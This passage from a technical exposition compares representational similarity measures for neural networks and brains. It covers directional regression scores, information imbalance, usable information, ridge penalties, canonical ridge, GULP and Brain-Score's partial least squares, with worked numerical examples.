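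One can build a hemi-metric from linear prediction by replacing the average error with the worst one. Let the distance from A to B be the largest error that the best linear prediction from A makes on any pattern of length one in B's span. In the example, the distance from A to B is 1, because B's span includes u₂ and A can't predict any of it. The distance from B to C is 0 and the distance from A to C is 1, so the triangle inequality holds. This measure is coarse, because the distance is 1 whenever the target has more independent directions than the source, however little variance the extra directions carry.

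### What a symmetric score leaves out

The main reply to the argument for symmetry is that a symmetric score can't show which system holds more, since swapping the systems leaves it unchanged. The average of the two regression scores has the same defect. Let u₃ = (½, −½, −½, ½) be a third pattern over the four photographs, uncorrelated with the animal and the setting. This pattern might distinguish bright photographs from dark ones.

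| A | B | R²(A→B) | R²(B→A) | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [u₁, 3u₂] | [u₁] | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| [√11u₁, 3u₂] | [√11u₁, 3u₃] | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

In the top row A contains B. In the bottom row each network carries something that the other lacks. The averages are identical.

The lower of the two scores, which Almudévar and Ortega prefer, does separate the rows, and so does the harmonic mean (0.18 for the top row). Neither shows which network contains the other. Taking the lower score doesn't produce a metric either. If three single-unit representations are at successive angles of 30 degrees, the score is 0.75 for each neighboring pair and 0.25 for the outer pair. The distances 1 − R² are then 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, which violate the triangle inequality.

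Direction matters in practice, even between networks that differ only in their random starting weights. *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* compared 25 BERT language encoders with different starting weights, and the related encoders ELECTRA and RoBERTa. For each ordered pair, an affine map predicted one encoder's vectors from the other's, and the distance was the largest error on any sentence. Some encoders were easier to predict than others, almost regardless of which encoder was used to predict them.

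The number of independent directions in an encoder, or its rank, explains part of this. On three collections of sentences, encoders with higher rank were harder to predict, with rank correlations of 0.31, 0.39 and 0.61. Rank didn't correlate significantly with how well an encoder predicted others. Given the upper limit on R² from the previous section, we would expect high-rank targets to be harder to predict, but we would also expect high-rank sources to predict better. The distance isn't divided by the size of the target's activations, so encoders with smaller activations would also look easier to predict.

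Williams accepts that prediction scores are useful for a different question, so the two sides disagree more about what "similarity" means than about the mathematics. Clustering a thousand networks requires a metric, but checking whether a large model has kept everything a small one represents requires prediction scores in both directions, reported separately.

### Information imbalance

Regression tests for containment by fitting a linear map. Information imbalance, which Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, introduced for datasets of any kind, fits no map at all. It checks whether inputs that are close together in A are also close together in B. For each input i, let j(i) be its nearest neighbor in A. Rank all the other inputs by their distance from i in B, with 1 for the closest, and let $r^B_{i,j(i)}$ be the rank of j(i) in that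 list. With n inputs, the information imbalance from A to B is

$$\Delta(A\to B)=\frac{2}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r^B_{i,j(i)}$$

If each point's nearest neighbor in A is also its nearest neighbor in B, every rank is 1 and Δ is 2/n, which is close to 0. If A carries no information about B, the ranks are spread evenly from 1 to n − 1, their mean is n/2 and Δ is 1. Unlike R², Δ is lower when prediction is better.

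*A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) gives the parabola y = x² as an example of one-way prediction. Suppose x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Inputs with nearly equal x have nearly equal y, so Δ(x→y) is close to 0. In the other direction, an input's nearest neighbor in y has an x of the opposite sign half the time. Those opposite-sign neighbors rank, on average, two thirds of the way down the input's list of neighbors in x, so Δ(y→x) is 2 × ½ × ⅔, or about 0.67. Linear regression scores 0 in both directions, because x and x² are uncorrelated over this range.

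Glielmo and colleagues plot the two values against each other, and the position of a pair on this plane shows how the representations are related:

| Δ(A→B) | Δ(B→A) | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0 | A and B are equivalent |
| Near 0 | Clearly higher | A contains B |
| Intermediate | About the same | Each shares some information and lacks some |
| Near 1 | Near 1 | A and B are independent |

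The test of the plane used points from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution whose spread along z was a tenth of its spread along x and y. Distances computed from all three coordinates were practically equivalent to distances from x and y alone. The full set of coordinates contained x, and x and y were independent.

xyz and xy are nearly equivalent by this measure because z hardly affects which points are neighbors. Linear containment is different, since regression from x and y recovers nothing of z, however small z is. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, note that information imbalance is invariant to rotation and uniform scaling. It isn't invariant to every invertible linear map, so it depends on the source's variances.

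In the four-photograph example, the top row of the table of averages has A = [u₁, 3u₂], which linearly contains B = [u₁]. Yet each photograph's nearest neighbor in A shows the other animal in the same setting, and in B that neighbor is as far away as any photograph. With many more inputs, the nearest neighbor would usually be close in every direction, including the weak ones, and the imbalance would fall. A high imbalance on a limited sample may therefore mean that A carries B's information weakly rather than not at all.

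#### Misreadings of the scale

Some papers misread the values. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) takes values around 0.5 to mean that two spaces predict each other symmetrically, and averages the two directions. A value of 0.5 means that a point's nearest neighbor in A is, on average, a quarter of the way down its list of neighbors in B, so A only partly predicts B. Symmetry depends on whether the values in the two directions are equal, not on how large they are. Averaging did little harm in that paper because the two values were mostly similar, but values of 0 and 1 would also average 0.5.

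*Physically-Relevant Information Learning in High-Dimensional Time-Derivatives Spaces* (2026) interprets a value of 0 from A to B as meaning that A and B hold equivalent information, but equivalence requires values near 0 in both directions. For the parabola, the value from x to y is near 0 even though y doesn't determine x. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) interprets both ends of the scale correctly and uses the asymmetry to check whether one space holds more information than the other.

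#### Results for text, images and scientific models

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, compared five language models of about seven billion parameters on sequences of 20 words and punctuation marks from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection. They treated values of 0.1 or less as a sign of containment. In every model, the intrinsic dimension (the number of independent features needed to describe the points locally) peaked in a band of intermediate layers. Pythia and OPT had the highest peaks, and their peak layers contained other models' representations without being contained by them. Between Pythia and OPT, the values were very small in both directions. As with regression, the sources with more dimensions were better predictors.

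Acevedo and colleagues first tested information imbalance on artificial data. They multiplied ten-dimensional random vectors by matrices of rank 1 to 10 and added noise. The measure showed that the original vectors predicted the noisy copies better than the copies predicted the originals. CKA, RSA and an index of shared neighbors tracked the overall loss of agreement, but because they are symmetric, they couldn't show which set of vectors better predicted the other.

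DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and the much smaller Llama3-8b were then compared on the same English sentences. Around the middle of the networks, each model's representations predicted the other's about equally well. In the second half, DeepSeek-V3 predicted Llama3-8b far better than the other way around. Translations showed a similar pattern within DeepSeek-V3. English and Italian sentences predicted each other equally well in the middle layers, but in the later layers English predicted Italian better than Italian predicted English.

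For images, they used photographs with five captions each. DeepSeek-V3 processed the captions and a vision model processed the photographs. The lowest values across the vision model's layers were:

| Vision model | DeepSeek-V3 → vision model | Vision model → DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (large) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| ImageGPT (large) | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The captions' representations were the better predictors in both cases. A photograph shows more than its captions mention, so this asymmetry probably reflects how the models arrange their inputs more than how much information the inputs contain.

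Acevedo and colleagues also tested CLIP, whose text and image networks were trained together to match. CLIP's lowest value was about 0.25, and they concluded that DeepSeek-V3 and DINOv2, which were trained separately, align more strongly than CLIP's two networks. That holds from text to image, where the separately trained pair has a value of 0.10. From image to text, its value is 0.30, which is worse than CLIP's 0.25, so the ranking of the two pairs depends on the direction. CLIP's values were also more nearly equal in the two directions.

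Agreement between models doesn't guarantee that what they share is useful. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. One passage in their appendix describes 0 as noise and 1 as complete alignment for nearly all their measures. That is backwards for information imbalance, but they define the measure and read the plots correctly.

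On inorganic materials like those in many of the models' training data, the pairs of models spread toward the corner of the plane where both values are 1. On large molecules unlike that training data, most pairs clustered near 0 in both directions, although the models predicted energies poorly. Edamadaka and colleagues infer that the models shared an incomplete description of the molecules. They needed the energy errors to infer this, because two representations can be equivalent even when both omit the same feature. A symmetric index restricted to shared near neighbors instead indicated more agreement on the inorganic materials than on the large molecules.

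Umar and colleagues found a closer link between information imbalance and performance in small image classifiers. They trained ten copies of each network from different starting weights and compared all 90 ordered pairs on 2,000 test images. As they widened the networks, the imbalance between copies fell, rose and fell again, much as the test error did when some training labels were wrong. In the narrower networks, representations learned from partly wrong labels were more informative than those learned from correct labels, but in very wide networks the two were about equally informative. Networks trained on entirely random labels had less informative representations and higher test error than networks with random weights.

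### Usable information

In information theory, mutual information is a symmetric measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose that x takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often and y = x². Then x has two bits of uncertainty, and y, which is either 1 or 4, has one. Learning x removes y's one bit, and learning y removes one of x's two bits, so the mutual information is one bit either way. The measure becomes directional only when we divide by the target's uncertainty, which gives 1 for predicting y from x and ½ for predicting x from y.

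Mutual information also counts any relationship between two networks' activations, however complicated, which makes it a poor test of whether one network contains another. If a network gives every input a distinct pattern of activations, that pattern identifies the input, which is enough in principle to compute any other network's activations. By this measure, all such networks would contain one another.

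Usable information, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020, restricts the readers to a chosen class V. Almudévar and Ortega define it as

$$I_{\mathcal V}(A\to B)=H_{\mathcal V}(B\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(B\mid A)$$

A reader here is a function that takes A and returns a probability distribution over possible values of B. H_V(B | A) is the lowest average of −log p that any reader in V achieves, where p is the probability (or density) the reader assigns to the true value of B. H_V(B | ∅) is the lowest average without access to A. The difference, H_V(B | ∅) − H_V(B | A), measures how much access to A improves the best prediction available in V.

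Regression is a special case. Let each reader predict a Gaussian distribution whose mean is a linear function of A and whose variance in every direction is a fixed σ². Then −log p is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant that cancels, and

$$I_{\mathcal V}(A\to B)=\frac{\lVert B\rVert_F^2-\min_W\lVert B-AW\rVert_F^2}{2n\sigma^2}$$

R²(A→B) is the linear readers' gain divided by ‖B‖_F²/(2nσ²), the most that any reader could gain. A score below 1 therefore shows only that linear readers can't extract everything in B from A, which may still contain the missing information. In the example with four values of x, linear readers score 0 in both directions. Readers that can also square their input score 1 from x to y but still 0 from y to x, because the positive and negative values of x cancel, so the best guess is always 0.

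Allowing a larger class of readers can raise the score but never lower it, so a claim of containment is hard to interpret unless the researcher specifies the class. The choice also affects whether containment is transitive. It is transitive for linear readers because composing two linear maps gives another linear map. It is not transitive for quadratic readers, which can compute x² from x and x⁴ from x², but not x⁴ from x. Almudévar and Ortega therefore assume a class that is closed under composition when they prove that two representations that can be reconstructed from each other also support the same tasks.

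The same definition covers containment for a single task. Let Y be the label a network has to predict. If the best reader with access to both A and B has no lower error than the best reader with access to A alone, then A contains everything about Y that these readers could get from B, even if it lacks much of B's other content. Model stitching estimates a quantity of this kind with a trained layer, and like regression it has a direction.

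## How the ridge penalty changes what is compared

Without a penalty, R²(A→B) does not depend on the variance spectrum of the source, A. With a ridge penalty it does, because predicting from a weak pattern in A requires a large weight, and the penalty discourages large weights. Under a very heavy penalty, the regression depends on the same product of A and B as CKA does.

### Shrinkage along each source direction

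The weights that minimize ‖B − AW‖_F² + λ‖W‖_F² are W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀB. Replacing A by its singular value decomposition gives the predictions:

$$AW=\sum_i \frac{a_i}{a_i+\lambda}\;u_i^A\,(u_i^A)^\top B$$

Ridge regression multiplies the prediction along A's i-th pattern by the shrinkage factor $a_i/(a_i+\lambda)$, where $a_i$ is, as before, the pattern's squared singular value. The factor is close to 1 when $a_i$ is much larger than λ, one half when the two are equal, and close to 0 when $a_i$ is much smaller. When λ is 0, every factor equals 1 and the prediction is the projection of B onto A's span.

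Suppose the target is a single pattern that lies along one source direction, with squared singular value s². The prediction recovers s²/(s² + λ) of the pattern and misses the rest, λ/(s² + λ). On the inputs used for fitting, the score is therefore

$$R^2_\lambda=1-\left(\frac{\lambda}{s^2+\lambda}\right)^2$$

For a general target, each overlap $m_{ij}$ counts in proportion to the target's variance $b_j$, as before, but also to this new factor:

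$$R^2_\lambda(A\to B)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\left[1-\left(\frac{\lambda}{a_i+\lambda}\right)^2\right]b_j\,m_{ij}}{\sum_j b_j}$$

Cases (a) and (b) from the earlier examples show the effect. In both, the target is the animal pattern, u₁, and the source carries both u₁ and the setting, u₂.

| Source | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 9 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3u₁, u₂] | 1 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| [u₁, 3u₂] | 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

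The two sources predict equally well without a penalty, but with a ridge penalty, the source that encodes the animal more strongly scores higher. A source can score low in the second row even though it encodes the animal, because reading the animal from it takes a large weight, which the penalty shrinks.

The effect of λ depends on its size relative to the $a_i$, which grow with the activations and with the number of inputs. Multiplying A by 10 has the same effect as dividing λ by 100, so a ridge score with a fixed λ is not invariant to uniform scaling of the source. A default such as the λ of 100 that Cloos and colleagues used may change one network's score a lot and another's very little. Some authors divide the squared error by n before adding the penalty, which makes their λ smaller than the one here by a factor of n.

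The penalty also reduces the advantage of a source with many weak directions. With the penalty, direction i contributes 1 − (λ/(a_i + λ))² toward the upper limit on R², instead of 1. Suppose a source has 100 directions with $a_i$ = 100/i², which ranges from 100 for the strongest to 0.01 for the weakest. At λ = 1, their contributions add up to about 21 instead of 100. If the target spans the same 100 directions with equal variance in each, the score falls from 1 to about 0.21.

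The ridge penalty can also represent noise in the source. If every source unit has independent noise of variance σ², a linear readout with weights W has an expected squared error of ‖B − AW‖_F² + nσ²‖W‖_F², which is the ridge objective with λ = nσ². *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks* (2025) reports simulations in which the ridge parameter affected the results in the same way as the variance of added noise.

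### When the penalty is very large

If λ is much larger than every $a_i$, the factor in square brackets is approximately 2a_i/λ, and the score becomes

$$R^2_\lambda(A\to B)\approx\frac{2}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\lVert A^\top B\rVert_F^2}{\lVert B\rVert_F^2}$$

The numerator is the same as CKA's. As λ grows, the ratio between the two rows in the table above approaches 9, which is also the ratio between the two CKA values, 0.994 and 0.110.

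The denominators still differ because CKA divides by ‖AᵀA‖_F and the ridge score doesn't, so larger source activations raise the ridge score but not CKA. The ridge score also falls to zero as λ grows, whereas CKA doesn't depend on λ. The two measures are less closely related at ordinary penalties. *Contravariance Theory* proves that near-perfect CKA then guarantees a high ridge score, but CKA can be near zero even when the ridge score is perfect.

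When the penalty λ is very large, the ridge weights are approximately AᵀB/λ. Each weight is proportional to the covariance between one source unit and one target unit, and is not adjusted for what the other source units already predict. *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2025), which uses ridge regression to relate the motion of particles to their surroundings, calls this regime trivial and recommends choosing a smaller penalty.

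### Penalties on both sides

In ridge regression only the source's weights carry a penalty. Canonical ridge, which Vinod introduced in 1976, is a version of CCA with a penalty on each side. It looks for the mix Aw and the mix Bv that maximize

$$\frac{(Aw)^\top(Bv)}{\sqrt{\lVert Aw\rVert^2+\kappa_A\lVert w\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\lVert Bv\rVert^2+\kappa_B\lVert v\rVert^2}}$$

and then continues with further pairs, as CCA does. If both penalties are 0, this is an ordinary correlation. Kornblith and colleagues showed that the squares of the successive maxima add up to

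$$S(\kappa_A,\kappa_B)=\sum_{i,j} f_i\,g_j\,m_{ij},\qquad f_i=\frac{a_i}{a_i+\kappa_A},\quad g_j=\frac{b_j}{b_j+\kappa_B}$$

These are the same overlaps as in the formulas for regression, CCA and CKA, but weighted by a shrinkage factor from each side. Without a penalty, a side's factors all equal 1, so its directions count equally. Under a very large penalty, the factors are proportional to the variances along those directions. A penalty therefore moves a side's weighting from CCA's toward CKA's.

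The sum shrinks toward zero as either penalty grows, so it needs a normalizer that shrinks with it. Kornblith and colleagues derived three upper bounds on the sum that can serve. Let p be the width of the narrower representation, which in their derivation is the target, and put the factors in descending order:

$$N_1=\sum_{i=1}^{p} f_i\,g_i,\qquad N_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{p} f_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{p} g_i^2},\qquad N_3=\sqrt{\sum_{\text{all }i} f_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{\text{all }j} g_j^2}$$

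| Penalty on source A | Penalty on target B | Normalizer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | N₁ or N₂ | CCA (mean squared correlation) |
| 0 | Infinite | N₁ | R²(A→B) |
| Infinite | Infinite | N₃ | Linear CKA |

In the first row, every factor is 1, N₁ and N₂ both equal p, and the ratio is the sum of the overlaps divided by p. In the second row, $f_i$ is 1 and $g_j$ approaches $b_j/\kappa_B$. The penalty $\kappa_B$ appears in both the sum and N₁, so it cancels, leaving the overlaps weighted by B's variances and divided by B's total variance. In the third row, both penalties cancel in the same way, leaving the variances of both sides.

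In this family, the penalty only determines whether a representation's variances count. Ordinary regression ignores the source's variances and uses the target's, so it has an infinite penalty on its target, even though nobody penalizes the target when fitting a regression. Its asymmetry is a difference in penalty between the two sides. Moving the infinite penalty from B to A gives R²(B→A), provided that A is no wider than B.

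No single normalizer produces all three measures. With an infinite penalty on both sides, N₁ leaves out the source's extra direction and so gives case (a) a score of exactly 1 instead of CKA's 0.994. With an infinite penalty on the target alone, N₃ gives the CKA between a whitened source and the original target, which equals R² only after the correction for dimensionality derived earlier. The condition on width also matters, as it did for projection-weighted CCA, because if the target is wider than the source, N₁ counts only the target's p strongest directions and gives R² divided by its upper limit.

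Between the extremes, the score can change quickly. Case (c) has A = [u₁, 10u₂] and B = [10u₁, u₂]. With the same penalty κ on both sides and N₃ as the normalizer, its scores are:

| κ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.80 | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.020 |

At κ = 10, the score equals the pair's Procrustes similarity. When $a_i$ is near κ, the shrinkage factor grows roughly as the square root of $a_i$, and Procrustes similarity also uses singular values rather than their squares.

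Ridge regression almost belongs to this family. If we set κ_A to λ, let κ_B go to infinity, and divide by B's total variance, we get 1 minus the minimized ridge objective (squared error plus weight penalty) as a fraction of ‖B‖_F². The usual R² leaves out the penalty. For the target u₁ and the source [3u₁, u₂] at λ = 1, the squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.09, so the score is 0.90 with the penalty and 0.99 without it.

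### Partial whitening, GULP and optimal readouts

Three later proposals also connect CCA to measures that depend on variance.

| Family | Setting | At one end | At the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial whitening | α, from 0 to 1 | Mean canonical correlation (α = 0) | Procrustes similarity (α = 1) |
| GULP | λ, from 0 upward | A distance based on CCA (λ = 0) | A relative of CKA (large λ) |
| Optimal readouts | Costs on activity and weights | CCA (activity only) | CKA (weights only) |

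Williams and colleagues partially whiten the activations by replacing each singular value s with αs + (1 − α). They then find the best rotation and take the arccosine of the resulting similarity, which gives a metric for every α. For case (c), the similarity is 1 at α = 0, 0.35 at α = 0.5 and 0.198 at α = 1. They describe the results at intermediate α as ridge-regularized canonical correlations, but the two methods treat weak directions differently. Ridge shrinks a direction with almost no variance to almost nothing, whereas partial whitening leaves it with a strength of about 1 − α. The effect of α also depends on the units of activation. In case (c), making both networks' activations ten times as large lowers the similarity at α = 0.5 from 0.35 to 0.22.

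**GULP.** The name stands for "GULP is Uniform Linear Probing", and probing means fitting a simple predictor to a network's activations. Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, first scale each representation to a total variance of 1. For a given signal, they fit one ridge regression from A and another from B with the same λ, and measure the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of predictions. They define the distance as the largest difference that any signal of limited size can produce, and give the formula

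$$d_\lambda^2=\sum_i f_i^2+\sum_j g_j^2-2\sum_{i,j} f_i\,g_j\,m_{ij}$$

where the factors use λ as the penalty on both sides. The last term contains the canonical-ridge sum.

The formula doesn't match the definition because it sums the squared differences over a complete set of uncorrelated signals, while the definition takes only the largest. For A = [u₁] and B = [u₂] with no penalty, the formula gives 2, but no signal of length one produces a squared difference above 1. The formula is still an upper bound on the largest squared difference and satisfies the triangle inequality. Harvey and colleagues interpret it as an average over signals.

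At λ = 0, the distance is zero when an invertible linear map relates the two representations. At any positive λ, it is zero only when a rotation relates them. For large λ, it approaches

$$\lambda^2 d_\lambda^2\to\frac{1}{D_A}+\frac{1}{D_B}-\frac{2\,\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)}{\sqrt{D_A D_B}}$$

where D_A and D_B are the effective dimensionalities. The distance can therefore rank pairs differently from CKA. Two networks with an effective dimensionality of 100 and a CKA of 0 get 0.02 on the right-hand side. Two networks with an effective dimensionality of 2 and a CKA of 0.9 get 0.1, so GULP puts them further apart. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship with CKA at large λ among small digit classifiers, but a looser one among ImageNet models, and attributed the difference to this normalization. They also found a nearly linear relationship with the Procrustes distance at intermediate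 λ, which surprised them. The square-root behavior of the shrinkage factor is a likely reason.

**Optimal readouts.** The downstream neuron that Harvey and colleagues use, introduced earlier, can face both kinds of penalty at once. To approximate a signal z, it chooses the weights w that maximize

$$\frac{1}{n}z^\top Aw-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma}{n}\lVert Aw\rVert^2+\delta\lVert w\rVert^2\right)$$

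Here γ penalizes the neuron's activity, which uses energy, and δ penalizes large weights, which require strong synapses. Setting γ = 1 and δ = λ gives ridge regression, and the mean squared difference between the ridge readouts of A and B is the squared GULP distance. The activity penalty alone gives CCA, and the weight penalty alone gives CKA. The weights of CKA's readouts are proportional to Aᵀz, like those of ridge regression with a very large λ.

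These equivalences hold if the signals have equal variance on every input and no correlation between inputs. Real downstream signals rarely meet these conditions, because a neuron that responds to one photograph of a cat will probably respond to another. *Constructing Representational Similarity Metrics Through Linear Decoding* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2025) relaxed them by using as signals one person's fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs in V4, a visual area. It compared 56 trained and untrained vision networks, and V4 responses from four people, by how similarly they could reproduce those signals. Among the trained networks, the clusters resembled those from CKA. The method also shows which networks succeed in similar ways, unlike a ranking by how well each network predicts V4.

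### How λ changes the ordering of networks

Boix-Adserà and colleagues varied λ from 10⁻⁶ to 1. Since the total variance is 1, no single direction has a variance larger than the highest λ.

The first experiment compared 400 fully connected networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, with 1 to 10 hidden layers of 100 to 1,000 units and four random starts for each design. The comparison used their last hidden layers on 60,000 images. At λ = 10⁻⁶, the distances mainly reflected rank, and the wide, shallow networks, which had the highest rank, differed most from one another. This is because, with no penalty, the squared distance is the sum of the two ranks minus twice the total overlap, so two networks of rank 1,000 that share 90% of their directions are as far apart as two networks of rank 100 that share none. At λ = 10⁻², the networks grouped by depth, as they did under Procrustes, and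 those of equal depth became more alike as they grew wider. At λ = 1, the arrangement resembled CKA's and roughly followed depth.

The choice of λ also affected comparisons during training and between layers. In 16 image classifiers trained from different starting weights, small values of λ emphasized differences that appeared midway through training, while with larger values the average distance fell smoothly. In ten BERT language encoders, small values grouped the early layers across networks but put the later layers far apart. Larger values grouped the later layers as well.

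Among well-known ImageNet models, a λ of 1 separated ResNets most clearly from the other main architecture families. This is only weak evidence that a large λ reveals what networks have learned, because untrained models from three of the families also formed separate clusters under every distance tested.

A more direct test is whether the distance between two networks predicts how differently their representations perform as inputs to a regression. Boix-Adserà and colleagues gave 5,000 ImageNet images random numerical labels, fitted a ridge regression to those labels from each of 37 models' representations, and compared the predictions on 3,000 other images. For every λ used in the regression, GULP with the same λ ranked the pairs of models best. This result was close to guaranteed, because the GULP formula averages over uncorrelated signals, and random labels are signals of that kind.

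Predicting age from photographs of faces was a harder test. When the regression used a λ of 1 or 10⁻⁶, GULP with the same λ far outperformed earlier distances. When the regression used 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻², the best version of GULP had a λ of 10⁻² and did about as well as CKA and Procrustes.

The best λ depended on the purpose. In tests on BERT encoders, GULP with a large λ best tracked differences in how well a simple classifier could use each layer for a new language task. GULP with a small λ, CCA and Procrustes were better at tracking differences in accuracy on unusual sentences.

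### Whether regularization makes similarity ambiguous

Kornblith and colleagues decided against canonical ridge. They wrote that choosing the penalties by cross-validation takes a lot of computation and that the result depends on sample size. They also objected that regularization improves predictions on new inputs but makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous. Boix-Adserà and colleagues reply that the penalty has a clear interpretation because it specifies the regressions whose predictions one wants to compare. They see an adjustable λ as an advantage because it lets one compare the networks at different levels of detail.

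A researcher who uses CCA or CKA has already decided how much weak patterns should count, because CCA corresponds to no penalty and CKA to an infinite one. An explicit λ at least makes that decision visible. The noise interpretation offers one way to set it, since a researcher who knows the noise variance σ² of the source units can use λ = nσ².

The objection is stronger when λ is chosen by cross-validation, which picks the penalty that predicts best on new inputs. That penalty varies with the noise and the number of inputs, and may differ between the pairs being compared. In the first table of this section, the sources [3u₁, u₂] at λ = 9 and [u₁, 3u₂] at λ = 1 both score 0.75. If cross-validation chose those penalties, the two would tie, even though the animal has nine times as much variance in the first source as in the second. Each score would be a fair estimate of how well its source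 predicts the target, but the tie would be weak evidence that the sources are similar.

The interpretation also applies only to linear regression. When Boix-Adserà and colleagues replaced it with logistic regression, which predicts categories, GULP no longer predicted how differently two networks would perform.

### Regularization in comparisons with the brain

Neuroscientists usually regularize to predict held-out responses, but how they regularize also affects which properties of a model raise its score. *When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction* (2026) ran the same predictions on three datasets with six penalties from 0 to 100 and found that performance was sensitive to the penalty.

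#### Partial least squares in Brain-Score

Brain-Score is a set of benchmarks for comparing vision models with the primate visual system. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, used it to predict the responses of 88 recording sites in V4 and 168 in inferior temporal cortex to 2,560 images. They used partial least squares with 25 components instead of ridge. This method finds the weighted sum of source units that has the greatest covariance with the target, keeping the total size of the weights fixed. It then finds further weighted sums in what remains and regresses the target on all of them.

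In partial least squares, the weights of the first component for a target unit b are proportional to Aᵀb, as ridge weights are under a very large penalty. With as many components as the source has independent directions, partial least squares is the same as ordinary regression. Using fewer components therefore acts like a larger λ. If the source is [3u₁, u₂] and the target is u₁ + u₂, one component explains 61% of the target's variance and two explain all of it.

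Kubilius and colleagues also reduced each model's activations to 1,000 principal components before the fit, to save time. This discards the source directions with the least variance, whereas ridge only shrinks them. Both steps make the score depend on the source's variance spectrum, and the reduction does so even without a λ.

#### R² and correlation

For each recording site, Brain-Score computes the correlation r between predicted and actual responses on held-out images, then reports the median over sites. Correlation does not depend on the overall size of the predictions, so it hides much of the effect of a ridge penalty. For the target u₁, the sources [3u₁, u₂] and [u₁, 3u₂] have R² scores of 0.75 and 0.19 at λ = 9, but r is 1 for both because the predictions are proportional to the target, though too small.

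Correlation changes when the penalty shrinks some patterns more than others. For the target u₁ + u₂ and the source [3u₁, u₂], ridge shrinks the setting pattern u₂ more than the animal pattern u₁. At λ = 9, R² is 0.47 and r is 0.83. As λ grows, R² falls toward zero, but r falls only to 0.78.

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) chose R² because they needed shares of variance to measure how much of the brain's response one set of features explains beyond another. Their R² compares the prediction error on held-out data with the error from always predicting the training mean. They set negative values to zero before averaging over brain locations.

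#### Separate penalties for groups of features

Researchers often predict brain responses from several groups of features at once, such as a language model's activations and the length of each sentence. Using the same λ for every group puts small groups at a disadvantage. Suppose every feature has variance 1 and λ is 10n. A pattern that only one feature carries has a squared singular value of about n, so ridge recovers it with an R² of 0.17. If 1,000 units all carry the same pattern, its squared singular value is about 1,000n and the R² exceeds 0.999, because the larger group repeats the same information.

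Banded ridge regression gives each group of features its own penalty. Rescaling the groups and keeping one λ is equivalent, because multiplying a group's features by c has the same effect as dividing its penalty by c². *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* explains that cross-validation can then remove an unhelpful group by giving it a very large penalty. *Neural encoding of linguistic features during natural sentence reading* notes that groups may also need different penalties because their features differ in units, sparsity or correlation with one another.

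Earlier work had found that GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1,600 units per layer, predicted the fMRI responses of people reading short passages surprisingly well even before training. Feghhi and colleagues reanalyzed these recordings with banded ridge and found that five simple features, one for the length of a sentence and four for its position in the passage, predicted the responses better on average than any combination that included the untrained model. A single shared penalty could have made the five features look weaker than they were.

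#### Other kinds of penalty

Ridge penalizes the squares of the weights, so it tends to spread a prediction over many source units. Lasso penalizes their absolute values, which favors predictions from a few units. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) compared the two for mapping one animal's brain responses to another's, along with soft matching, a stricter method that pairs units more directly. Ridge was best at distinguishing brain areas, and its scores followed the visual hierarchy more closely than those from soft matching. Lasso also predicted less accurately than ridge. The researchers had only 1,000 response patterns, so they could not test whether a more flexible, nonlinear map would have done better.

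## How sample size, layer width and preprocessing move the scores

In practice, experimenters compare two systems on only a few hundred or a few thousand of the inputs of interest, and neuroscientists record only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain area. Such limited data can make unrelated representations look alike or identical ones look different. Preprocessing, such as averaging activations over image positions or rescaling each recorded response, can also change the scores and sometimes reverse a ranking.

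### Layers as wide as the number of inputs

Kornblith and colleagues proved that an index can't distinguish between very wide layers if it is invariant to every invertible linear map. Suppose the index s(A, C) doesn't change when we apply such a map to A. If A₁ and A₂ have p units each and both have rank n, the number of inputs, then s(A₁, C) = s(A₂, C) for every C.

We can construct an invertible linear map from A₁ to A₂. The n rows of A₁ are linearly independent, so we can add p − n more rows to make a square invertible matrix S₁. We do the same with A₂ to get S₂. The matrix M = S₁⁻¹S₂ is invertible, and S₁M = S₂. The first n rows of this equation are A₁M = A₂, so the index must give A₁ and A₂ the same value.

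Centering limits the rank to n − 1, and the theorem then applies to any layer that reaches that rank. With four photographs, a layer needs only three independent units for CCA to give it a perfect score against any other. Kornblith and colleagues note that some convolutional layers have more units than the training set has images, so an invariant index could require more images than were used to train the network.

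Regression is invariant only on the source side, so a source this wide scores 1 against any target, but the reverse score can be low. Suppose A has 99 independent random units, B has 10 unrelated ones, and there are 100 inputs. Then R²(A→B) is 1, but B spans only 10 of the 99 available dimensions, so R²(B→A) is about 0.10 on average. This gap is due only to the difference in width.

### What cross-validation repairs and what it adds

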